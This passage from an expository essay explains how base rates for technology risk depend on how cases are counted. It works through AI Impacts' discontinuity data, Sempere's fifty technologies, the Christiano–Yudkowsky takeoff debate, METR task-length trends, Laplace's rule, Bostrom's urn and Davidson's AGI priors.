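The catalogue's date is also an advantage, because a list that was complete in 1900 can't lose the technologies that people abandoned in 1930. This is the same as choosing the Mediterranean dieters when they are young. Somebody could also use the method going forward by recording every warning about a new technology in a few chosen newspapers in 2026, writing down what would count as each warning coming true, and checking them all in 2046. Pessimists Archive could do this with its own contributors, though it would have to include the warnings it finds convincing.

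If no complete list exists, we can still calculate limits on the danger rate. Suppose we know of n cases, k of them dangerous, and at most m are missing. The true danger rate is at least k ÷ (n + m), if all the missing cases were harmless, and at most (k + m) ÷ (n + m), if all of them were dangerous. With 73 technologies in use, 3 of them dangerous, and 27 missing, the rate is between 3% and 30%.

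We can also calculate how many missing cases it would take to overturn a claim. The claim that most feared technologies are harmless would fail only if at least 67 dangerous ones were missing from the list, since 67 would bring the count to 70 of each kind. The claim that at least 95% are harmless would fail if just one dangerous technology were missing, since 4 out of 74 is 5.4%. People who argue that AI will be fine because other technologies were fine usually need something like the 95% claim.

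We can guess how many cases are missing by comparing two lists, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one historian lists 40 feared technologies, another lists 30, and 12 are on both. The second historian found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the second historian also found 30% of all feared technologies, there are 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different technologies, so about 42 are missing from both.

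This works only if the historians searched independently. If they read the same books, their lists will overlap more and the record will look more complete than it is. If 24 technologies were on both lists, the estimated total would drop to 50 and only four would seem to be missing. The method also can't detect cases that neither historian could have found, such as a design that a company dropped before any outsider heard of it.

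## Counting the same history at several grains: how often technology jumps ahead of trend

Even a complete list of cases can yield several base rates, because whoever counts them has to choose a grain. For example, AI Impacts published the data from its study of discontinuities, so anyone can count the same jumps by technology, by trend, by data point or by year.

AI Impacts undertook its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) because researchers disagree about whether AI will reach human-level ability gradually or in a leap. According to the investigation, AI that arrived in a leap would be more likely to come sooner than predicted, cause large shifts in power and be dangerous. Which path is more likely also affects what safety researchers should do now. If progress is gradual, they can extrapolate present trends to estimate when AI will reach human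 level, but if a leap is likely, it is more useful to study how to prepare and what might give warning.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could consider the amount each worker gins in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. They excluded measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street after her household found a cheaper shop.

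For each new data point, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then. They usually assumed linear growth (the same amount each year) or exponential growth (the same percentage each year). They then calculated how many years the improvement since the previous point would have taken at the old rate, and subtracted the years it actually took.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a good example:

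1. The record average speed for a crossing rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 knots in 1909, or about 0.221 knots a year.
2. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at about 106 knots, which beat the record by 80 knots.
3. At the old rate, a gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years.
4. Almost ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was about 351 years ahead of trend.

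AI Impacts counts moderate discontinuities, worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, as well as large ones. Because of the subtraction in the last step, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

Finally, a researcher judges whether the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new point to be surprising. If so, the discontinuity is "robust". Columbus's second voyage in 1493 crossed the Atlantic at a speed 1,465 years ahead of trend, but that trend was too short to mean much, so the discontinuity isn't robust. Only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities passed this test.

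The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of trend. But British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity on a definite date, here in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Grace points out that it couldn't have been much further ahead, since the curve reached infinity about a decade later. But by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

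### The same jumps at different grains

Ten events caused all 14 large, robust discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, broke three overlapping trends in the height of structures, the *Great Eastern* two trends in ship size, and the 1919 flight two in Atlantic crossings. The other seven broke one trend each: two telegraph cables, a bridge, a German long-range gun, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor.

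| Unit | Cases | Share with a large, robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| An area of technology, such as bridges | 21 | 43% (9 areas) |
| A trend, such as the longest bridge span | 38 | 32% (12 trends) |
| A calendar year from 1801 to 2020, in any of the trends | 220 | 4% (8 years) |
| A new data point in a trend | Varies by trend | 1.4% on average |
| A year of one trend | Varies by trend | 0.1% on average |

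A unit can be coarse in one way and fine in another. The third row's unit covers only a year but combines all the trends, so its rate is about forty times the rate for a year of one trend. All the events except the pyramid happened after 1800, two of them in 1858.

The unit can also be an amount of progress. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps contributed an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% among trends with at least one such jump. Jumps can therefore be rare among data points and still account for a good deal of a technology's progress.

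### Why 32% and 1.4% describe the same history

The formula that gave an airline's chance of an accident in a year also works for jumps. If each case, such as a data point, has an independent chance p of being a jump, the chance that none of k cases is one is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1.4%, the chance rises quickly as the group grows:

| Data points in the group (k) | Chance of at least one jump |
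|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 27 | 32% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |

A trend with 27 new data points has a 32% chance of containing a jump. A trend that lasts 385 years has the same chance if the chance of a jump is 0.1% a year. Multiplying the number of data points or years by the chance of a jump in each would give 38% for both, which is too high because it counts a trend with two jumps twice.

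Real trends vary in length. AI Impacts had about five data points for explosives and about seventy for transatlantic passenger speed. But we can check the agreement without knowing the lengths. If 14 jumps fell at random on 38 trends, each would miss a particular trend with probability 37/38, so all 14 would miss it with probability (37/38)¹⁴, or 69%. We should therefore expect about 31% of the trends, or about 12, to have at least one jump, and AI Impacts found 12. We should also expect about two trends to have more than one, and it found two.

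The agreement breaks down for the less convincing jumps.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number | Trends affected if scattered at random | Trends actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (more than 10 years) | 88 | 34 | 20 |
| Large (more than 100 years) | 39 | 25 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities are concentrated in about half of the trends. The tonnage of British warships had eleven, and all of them disappear if we fit a hyperbola instead. When the assumed curve is wrong, point after point lands ahead of it, so one mistake can look like a long run of jumps. The formula would greatly overestimate how many trends such jumps affect, because they aren't independent.

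The robust jumps aren't fully independent either. The pyramid accounts for three of the 14, each necessarily in a different trend, so the close match is partly luck. Still, someone who quotes 1.4% to rebut 32% has only changed the size of the group.

### How the choice of measure changes the rate

People who agree on the unit can still get different rates by measuring different things. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched what people were trying to achieve. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the main purpose. A "performance proxy", such as the cotton each worker gins in a day, comes close to the main purpose. The group also separated products that people use from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

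| Kind of measure | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 81% | 69% | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 50% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 33% | 0% | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 13% | 13% | 0.6 |

These figures include the discontinuities that weren't robust. They suggest that progress is smoother on the things people care about most, but the evidence is thin, because there are only six performance trends and the product features include several overlapping measures of tall structures and big ships. Grace adds that people may be better at noticing jumps in features, in which case the features in the study would be unusually prone to jumps.

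Nuclear weapons show how much the choice of measure can matter for a single technology. Over about a thousand years before them, explosives went from releasing about half as much energy as the same weight of TNT to about twice as much. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki released about 4,500 times as much energy as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

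There was no such jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. In 1946, an atomic explosion equal to a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 if we count only the cost of making one more bomb, and about $111,000 if we spread the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine. These estimates are rough. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which the pilot about to drop the Nagasaki bomb told an admiral it had cost about $25 million, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, it is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons were any cheaper for the same energy. Atomic explosions did become cheap, but over decades. Under an American plan reported in 2013, the figure would be about $400.

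AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people care more about the cost of explosives than about energy per weight, so they search harder for ways to reduce cost, and there are plenty of small improvements to find. Another possible explanation it considers is that a few years before the bomb, even physicists mostly thought it impossible, so nobody had weighed up a small, early investment and rejected it.

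For some purposes, though, cost is the wrong measure. A finance ministry might have seen little change in 1945, but the change was enormous for anyone defending a city, since a single aircraft could now destroy it. One critic of this kind of research complained that anyone who searches enough archives can find a measure on which an upheaval looks continuous. He thought it more useful to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and gave the example of large European ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan.

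The printing press is a less clear case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports five discontinuities in the number of books produced between 600 and 1800, the last two after Gutenberg invented his press. None was robust, because the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart and a point can easily land a century ahead of a rough trend by chance. The price of books dropped steeply after the press appeared, but it had apparently dropped about as much when paper replaced parchment. The press more clearly changed the *rate* of growth. The output of books had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43.

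Such changes of pace often accompany jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' bias towards jumpy trends by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which weren't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged each technology mainly by reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the discontinuities "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors, and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

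Twelve out of 50 is 24%. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would count as large and robust if somebody examined them as thoroughly as AI Impacts examined its trends, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. His sampling frame is better than AI Impacts', but his judgements are looser. He made them alone, and he acknowledged that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many.

His yearly rates depend heavily on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. Some of these technologies have very long prehistories, so he recalculated without printing, counting from 1750 or from when each technology began, whichever was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year.

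That 1% applies only to technologies that did jump. The eleven he used went a combined 969 years before jumping. If each of the 38 technologies without a big jump had gone 150 years without one, they would add 5,700 years and lower the rate to 11 ÷ 6,669, or about 0.16% a year. Sempere made a similar correction. He multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, which brought him back to 0.1%.

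Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, objected that the 50 entries weren't equal units, since they included both robotics and condoms. Robotics covers many technologies, so we might expect a jump somewhere in it even if jumps were rare. He concluded that the rate for a single technology could be much lower than the rate for entries on the list. He thought AI might also be a broad category, in which case the rate for entries would be about right. But he wasn't sure this rate was the right one for AI safety, since a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than a jump in predicting geopolitics.

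Sempere tested the objection by dividing his list into broad and narrow categories.

| Size of jump | Broad categories (21) | Narrow categories (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

Broad categories had no more big jumps than narrow ones, but they had more medium ones. The sample is small. The first row compares 5 broad categories with 7 narrow ones, and the second compares 6 with 3. If each broad category were equivalent to two independent narrow ones, the grouping formula would predict big jumps in 1 − 0.76², or 42%, of the broad categories. That is about nine of the 21, and the chance of finding five or fewer would still be about 7%. If each were equivalent to three, we would expect about twelve, and five would be very surprising.

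Sempere suggested an explanation that doesn't depend on luck. It may be easier to improve candles by 1% than to improve aviation by 1%, since a large jump in one part of a field makes only a small difference to the whole. A broad category such as robotics is therefore more likely to contain a jump, but may be no more likely to jump as a whole. His data include some jumps of both kinds. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* has a single entry for nuclear history, for example, and notes two jumps within it, the first atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb.

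### How Christiano and Yudkowsky read the same cases

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated in writing whether AI would take off suddenly. Christiano expected the world economy to double in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this one would already transform the world.

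Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, he said, there was a pile that almost could. A chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, the neutrons dwindle to less than 0.005% of the original number after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they multiply about 22,000 times. The two piles are nearly identical in construction, but only the second works as a reactor. Yudkowsky added that the Wright brothers had built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower.

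Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the Flyer. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, his view was that airplanes had to become much better before they were important, and that aviation grew into an industry as they improved. He thought few people had worked on flight because the first machines were worth little. He argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards generally attract more people to do it. He expected AI to be a giant industry, in which big surprises are rare, by the time it can transform the world.

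| Case | Yudkowsky, looking at a prototype | Christiano, looking at an industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | The pile either sustains a reaction or doesn't | The bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars |
| Flight | No earlier machine was a slower version of the Flyer | The Flyer mattered little until others had improved it |
| The game of Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend | Few people had spent much money on Go programs |

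Christiano and Yudkowsky were using different units. Christiano said he expected AI to be like computers, cars, trains, solar panels and almost everything else, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano thought even the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar, which is consistent with AI Impacts' estimates of the bomb's cost. Yudkowsky replied that there must be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, and that we learn little about the weapons from it.

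On Go they also disagreed about the measure. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, which followed AlphaGo, was five or six years ahead of trend. He then recalculated using Elo, a rating based on who beats whom. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. It therefore represented 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead. After allowing for better hardware and a rating method that exaggerates such gaps, he settled on about ten years, right at AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. A small change in the corrections would therefore determine whether Go counts as a jump.

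The Atlantic crossings show how both men could be partly right. Grace explains that the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it couldn't fly nearly that far. Planes kept getting faster, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, sixteen years of improvement in speed showed up in the crossing record at once. Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to break by a wide margin a record held by planes at under 300 knots. Smooth progress therefore produced a sudden jump, as Yudkowsky would expect. But someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, which favours Christiano.

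Christiano's best argument was that batteries, solar panels, microscopes and robots improve a little each year, so a forecaster who expects the same the next year is nearly always right. He thought Yudkowsky must be making this forecast for every technology except AI, and he wanted to know why AI was different. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had suddenly produced humans from something like chimpanzees, and that this was a closer precedent for AI. He admitted there were too few such cases for a proper outside view.

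Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, doubted that the record of technology in general was relevant. He said that once we know we are building something like a new human mind, using the base rate for all technologies is like walking into a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that he would start from a rate of about 5%, as if one technology in 20 had made such a jump, and adjust it as he learned more. He said we can reasonably doubt that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home, then change our minds when we hear that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He had so far heard nothing comparable about AI.

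Sempere read this exchange and objected that his own rate, 24%, was much higher than 5%. Someone replied that the 24% was for a big jump at any point in a technology's history, while the debate was about a jump at one point, when AI reaches roughly human level. The two rates are compatible, because if we divide a technology's history into five stretches and give each a 5% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

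### Has AI itself jumped?

The same disagreements arise over AI's own record. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts included had a discontinuity of even ten years. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

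Sempere suggested that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. One commenter called it almost a perfect example of *continuous* progress. On perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, GPT-3 did about as well as earlier models had led OpenAI to expect from a larger one. Another replied that perplexity isn't what matters. A model could be on trend at predicting text and still leap ahead at reasoning or writing code, and a leap in any ability with strategic importance would be enough. (Both doubted that GPT-3 had made one.)

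Measuring models by size gives a similar answer to measuring them by perplexity. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before, had 17 billion, and GPT-2, introduced the year before that, had 1.5 billion. At the pace set by those two earlier models, a tenfold increase took almost a year, so GPT-3 was only seven or eight months ahead of trend.

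This result shows that when jumps are measured in years, almost nothing can count as a discontinuity in a trend that is already fast. One commenter calculated that a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, five years in and about to finish, would have spent about a trillion dollars, compared with about $100 million for the largest known AI projects of the time. Yet spending on computing was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly under four years ahead of trend, too little for AI Impacts to count.

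Later measurements make the difficulty worse. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Ten years at that rate is about 17 doublings, or a factor of 145,000. To qualify as a moderate discontinuity, a model would therefore have to jump at once from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take more than 70 years of full-time work.

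In January 2026 METR repeated the measurement with more tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. This is a faster rate rather than a jump. A year of progress at the new pace equals about 19 months at the old one, so AI would take some sixteen years to get ten years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts would switch to the new trend before then, because it generally does so from the third data point at a faster rate onward.

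Years of past progress are a sensible unit for comparing pyramids with missiles, but people preparing for dangerous AI need to know how many months they have. Suppose that AI is harmless while it can handle only a week's work, about 40 hours, and becomes dangerous when it can handle a year's, about 2,000 hours. That is a 50-fold increase, or between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the increase takes a little over three years. At the newer pace, it takes two. Neither case involves a discontinuity, but the faster pace leaves about fifteen fewer months to prepare.

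## Turning a count into a probability when the event has never happened

AI Impacts could estimate how often technology jumps because its record contained some jumps. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. Dividing zero events by any number of cases gives a base rate of zero, which would mean both are impossible. Hardly anyone believes that, so forecasters need another way to get a probability from a count of zero.

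### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that before the first day every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, his rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next trial at

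(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession gives the share we would get by adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the outcome occurred and one in which it didn't. After three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. For something that has never happened in n trials, the chance is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year is a trial, ten years without an event give a chance of 1 in 12 for the next year.

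Laplace's starting assumption belongs to a family called *beta priors*, which let us begin with other beliefs. The general rule is

(α + s) ÷ (α + β + n).

- p is the unknown chance that the outcome occurs in any one trial. It doesn't appear in the rule, which gives our best estimate of it.
- s is the number of real trials in which the outcome occurred.
- n is the number of real trials.
- α (alpha) is the number of imaginary trials in which it occurred.
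- β (beta) is the number of imaginary trials in which it didn't.

Before any trials, the beta prior gives each value of p a probability density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 makes the density flat and gives Laplace's rule. The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred setting both to one half. Someone who thinks an event has about a 1% chance per trial could set α to 1 and β to 99, or α to 10 and β to 990. Both priors start with an estimate of 1%, but a hundred trials without the event lower the first estimate to 0.5% and the second only to 0.91%.

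### Why the unit weighs most when the count is zero

When there are plenty of events, the imaginary trials hardly matter. If 50 out of 1,000 inventions had caused disasters, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 5.1% chance of causing one, and Jeffreys's version would give 5.0%. If none had, they would give 0.10% and 0.05%, so the choice of rule alone would halve the estimate.

Past disasters would also help us choose the unit. With 50 disasters, we could check whether they came at a steady rate per year, became more common as people invented more, or all happened in a few fields. A record with no disasters fits all three patterns equally well, so we have to choose the unit without help from the data.

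The choice matters because of how the rule treats a longer period. The chance of getting through m more trials safely after n safe ones is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for the next trial, times (n + 2) ÷ (n + 3) for the one after, and so on. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event is therefore

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

This probability is almost exactly the share of all trials, past and future, that are still to come. Suppose the event has not happened in 60 years and we want the chance that it happens in the next 20. Counting in years gives 20 ÷ 81, or about 25%. Counting in months gives nearly the same answer because it multiplies the number of past and future trials by twelve. But if each experiment counts as a trial, and people will run as many in the next 20 years as they did in the past 60, the chance is about 50%.

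The starting date can matter even more. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which by Laplace's rule gives a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next century. If we count only from 1945, on the grounds that people couldn't have destroyed themselves before nuclear weapons, the chance is 100 ÷ 182, or 55%. Neither figure is believable. The first depends on treating a Stone Age year as good evidence about a year with nuclear weapons, and the second depends on assuming that in 1945 humanity had an even chance of dying out within a year.

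### Twenty fields and a thousand inventions

Suppose history contains 20 fields of technology with 50 inventions in each, and none has ended civilization. What is the chance that something new will?

If we count each invention as one case, there have been 1,000 safe trials, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of the event at 1 in 1,002, or 0.1%, for the next invention. If we count each field instead, there have been 20 safe trials, and the chance for the next field is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The second figure is about 45 times the first, so a person can reassure or alarm us by choosing which one to quote.

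They describe different things, however, so to compare them we have to group the inventions into a field. The chance that at least one of the next 50 inventions causes a catastrophe is 50 ÷ (1,000 + 50 + 1), or 4.8%. The two ways of counting give nearly the same probability for a field, so almost all of the gap comes from whether we treat AI as one new invention or a whole new field.

They agree this well only because the record is fairly long.

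| Safe fields so far | Chance for the next field, counting fields | Chance for the next field, counting inventions and grouping them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe to whatever we count as a trial. If each invention is a trial, a catastrophe somewhere in the first field is almost certain, because a field contains many inventions. Each field without a catastrophe reduces the influence of that starting assumption.

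For the two estimates to agree, the new field must also be about as large as the old ones. If AI turns out to contain 500 inventions, counting inventions gives a probability of 500 ÷ 1,501, or 33%, while counting fields still gives 4.5%. Someone who calls AI a field therefore has to say whether a bigger field is more dangerous.

### Independence and clustering

Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are independent once we know p, the probability that an invention is catastrophic, so each safe invention counts equally as evidence. This assumption is doubtful if dangers cluster. Inventions in one field share materials, methods and scientific principles, so one field might contain several catastrophic inventions and another none. In that case, fifty safe inventions in dentistry are weak evidence that the first invention in an unexplored field will be safe.

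Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as households, have a rough correction for this. They divide the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two members of the same group. Here k is 50. A ρ of 0 means inventions in the same field are no more alike than any others, and a ρ of 1 means a field is either entirely dangerous or entirely safe.

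| Correlation within a field (ρ) | Independent trials that 1,000 inventions are worth | Chance for one invention in a new field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.5% |

Even a weak correlation makes a single invention in a new field look about six times as risky. With complete clustering, one invention is as risky as its whole field, so it no longer matters much whether we count AI as an invention or a field, provided the field is new. If AI is a branch of computing, which has a long safe record, clustering makes it look safer. Nobody can estimate the correlation, ρ, from a record with no catastrophes in it. We could check whether smaller disasters, such as industrial accidents, cluster by field, but we would have to assume that catastrophes follow the same pattern.

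### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. For example, nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to make, but physicists didn't know that until they had done the physics. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, it might have been a black ball.

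The chance that the next ball is black depends on what counts as a ball. It is 1 in 1,002 if the thousand inventions are balls and 1 in 22 if the twenty fields are. But Bostrom also asked whether the urn contains a black ball at all, because people will eventually draw it if they keep going. Suppose the urn started with 10,000 inventions, in 200 fields, and every possible number of black balls was equally likely. After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance that at least one of the rest is black is 9,000 ÷ 10,001, or about 90%. After 20 safe fields, it is 180 ÷ 201, also about 90%. The unit makes almost no difference to this chance because people have drawn a tenth of the urn either way.

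That 90% comes mostly from the starting assumption, which gives an urn of 10,000 inventions only a 1 in 10,001 chance of containing no black balls. It would also be reasonable to start with a 50% chance of no black balls and spread the other 50% evenly over the remaining possibilities. The chance of a black ball anywhere in the urn then falls to 0.09% after 1,000 safe inventions, but only to 4.1% after 20 safe fields. The choice of unit still affects the result because 1,000 safe draws are much stronger evidence than 20.

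The urn analogy illustrates that a good record doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't use it to estimate the risk. It also implies that people draw at random from a fixed mixture, whereas real inventors search near what they have already found, with increasingly powerful tools. If the black balls are mostly near the bottom, a safe record from the top is weak evidence about them.

### Davidson's forecast of AGI

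The same arithmetic can be applied to AGI, where the event that hasn't happened is a success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing they use, and whether they have built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

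By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's unmodified rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and 16 ÷ 81, or 20%, for the sixteen years to 2036. Davidson rejected this rule because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. He also objected that these early figures depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if a trial is two years and 99% if it is a month.

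He gave the example of a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will probably last about another month, but we know that most buildings last much longer. The rule leaves out what we knew before the count began, and for AGI we knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

Davidson therefore used the general beta prior, which he described with four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first trial, or α ÷ (α + β). Laplace's rule sets it at 50%, but Davidson's central estimate for a year of research was 1 in 300.
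- The number of *virtual successes* is α, which determines how fast failures lower the estimate. He preferred a value between 0.5 and 1.
- The *start date* is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The *definition of a trial* may be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computing.

If the first-trial probability is 1 in F, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1 ÷ (F + n/α), where α is the number of virtual successes. With F = 300 and α = 1, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, about a fifth of what the plain Laplace rule gives.

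Six decades of failure make little difference to the forecast in this model, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries wouldn't have expected it by 2020 anyway. Davidson concluded that a long history of failure is a poor reason for a very low forecast. To get a forecast below 1% in this model, a person must have thought before the research began that AGI would probably take more than a thousand years.

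The number of virtual successes matters little within his range. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, fifty years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 150 with one virtual success, 1 in 600 with a tenth of one, and 1 in 105 with ten. He thought the drop to 1 in 600 was too large and the drop to 1 in 105 too small.

Choosing a start date also requires deciding how much each year should count. Someone could start the count around 5000 BC instead of 1956, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since then. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, this cuts the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%, but it treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rose to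 between 4% and 5%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | One case | First-trial probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | A field's goal | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a conservative view and 1/50 on an optimistic one |
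| Very influential technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A technology | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view |
| Developments that transformed work and society | A development | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | A conjecture | About 1/170 |

He considered the scientific fields the most informative class. He listed 11 goals that fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. The optimistic figure gives a field a 50% chance of success within about 50 years, and the conservative one gives it a 25% chance within 100. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within decades.

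Davidson used the technologies being pursued in 2020 as a check. If researchers were pursuing ten technologies that could each transform the world, and each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect several to arrive each decade. Davidson expected fewer than one every twenty years, which sets an upper limit on that yearly chance. He derived a limit from past transformations by assuming that there have been two in history and weighting each year by how much technological progress occurred in it. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, from AI Impacts, but he thought proving a theorem was the least like building AGI.

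He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

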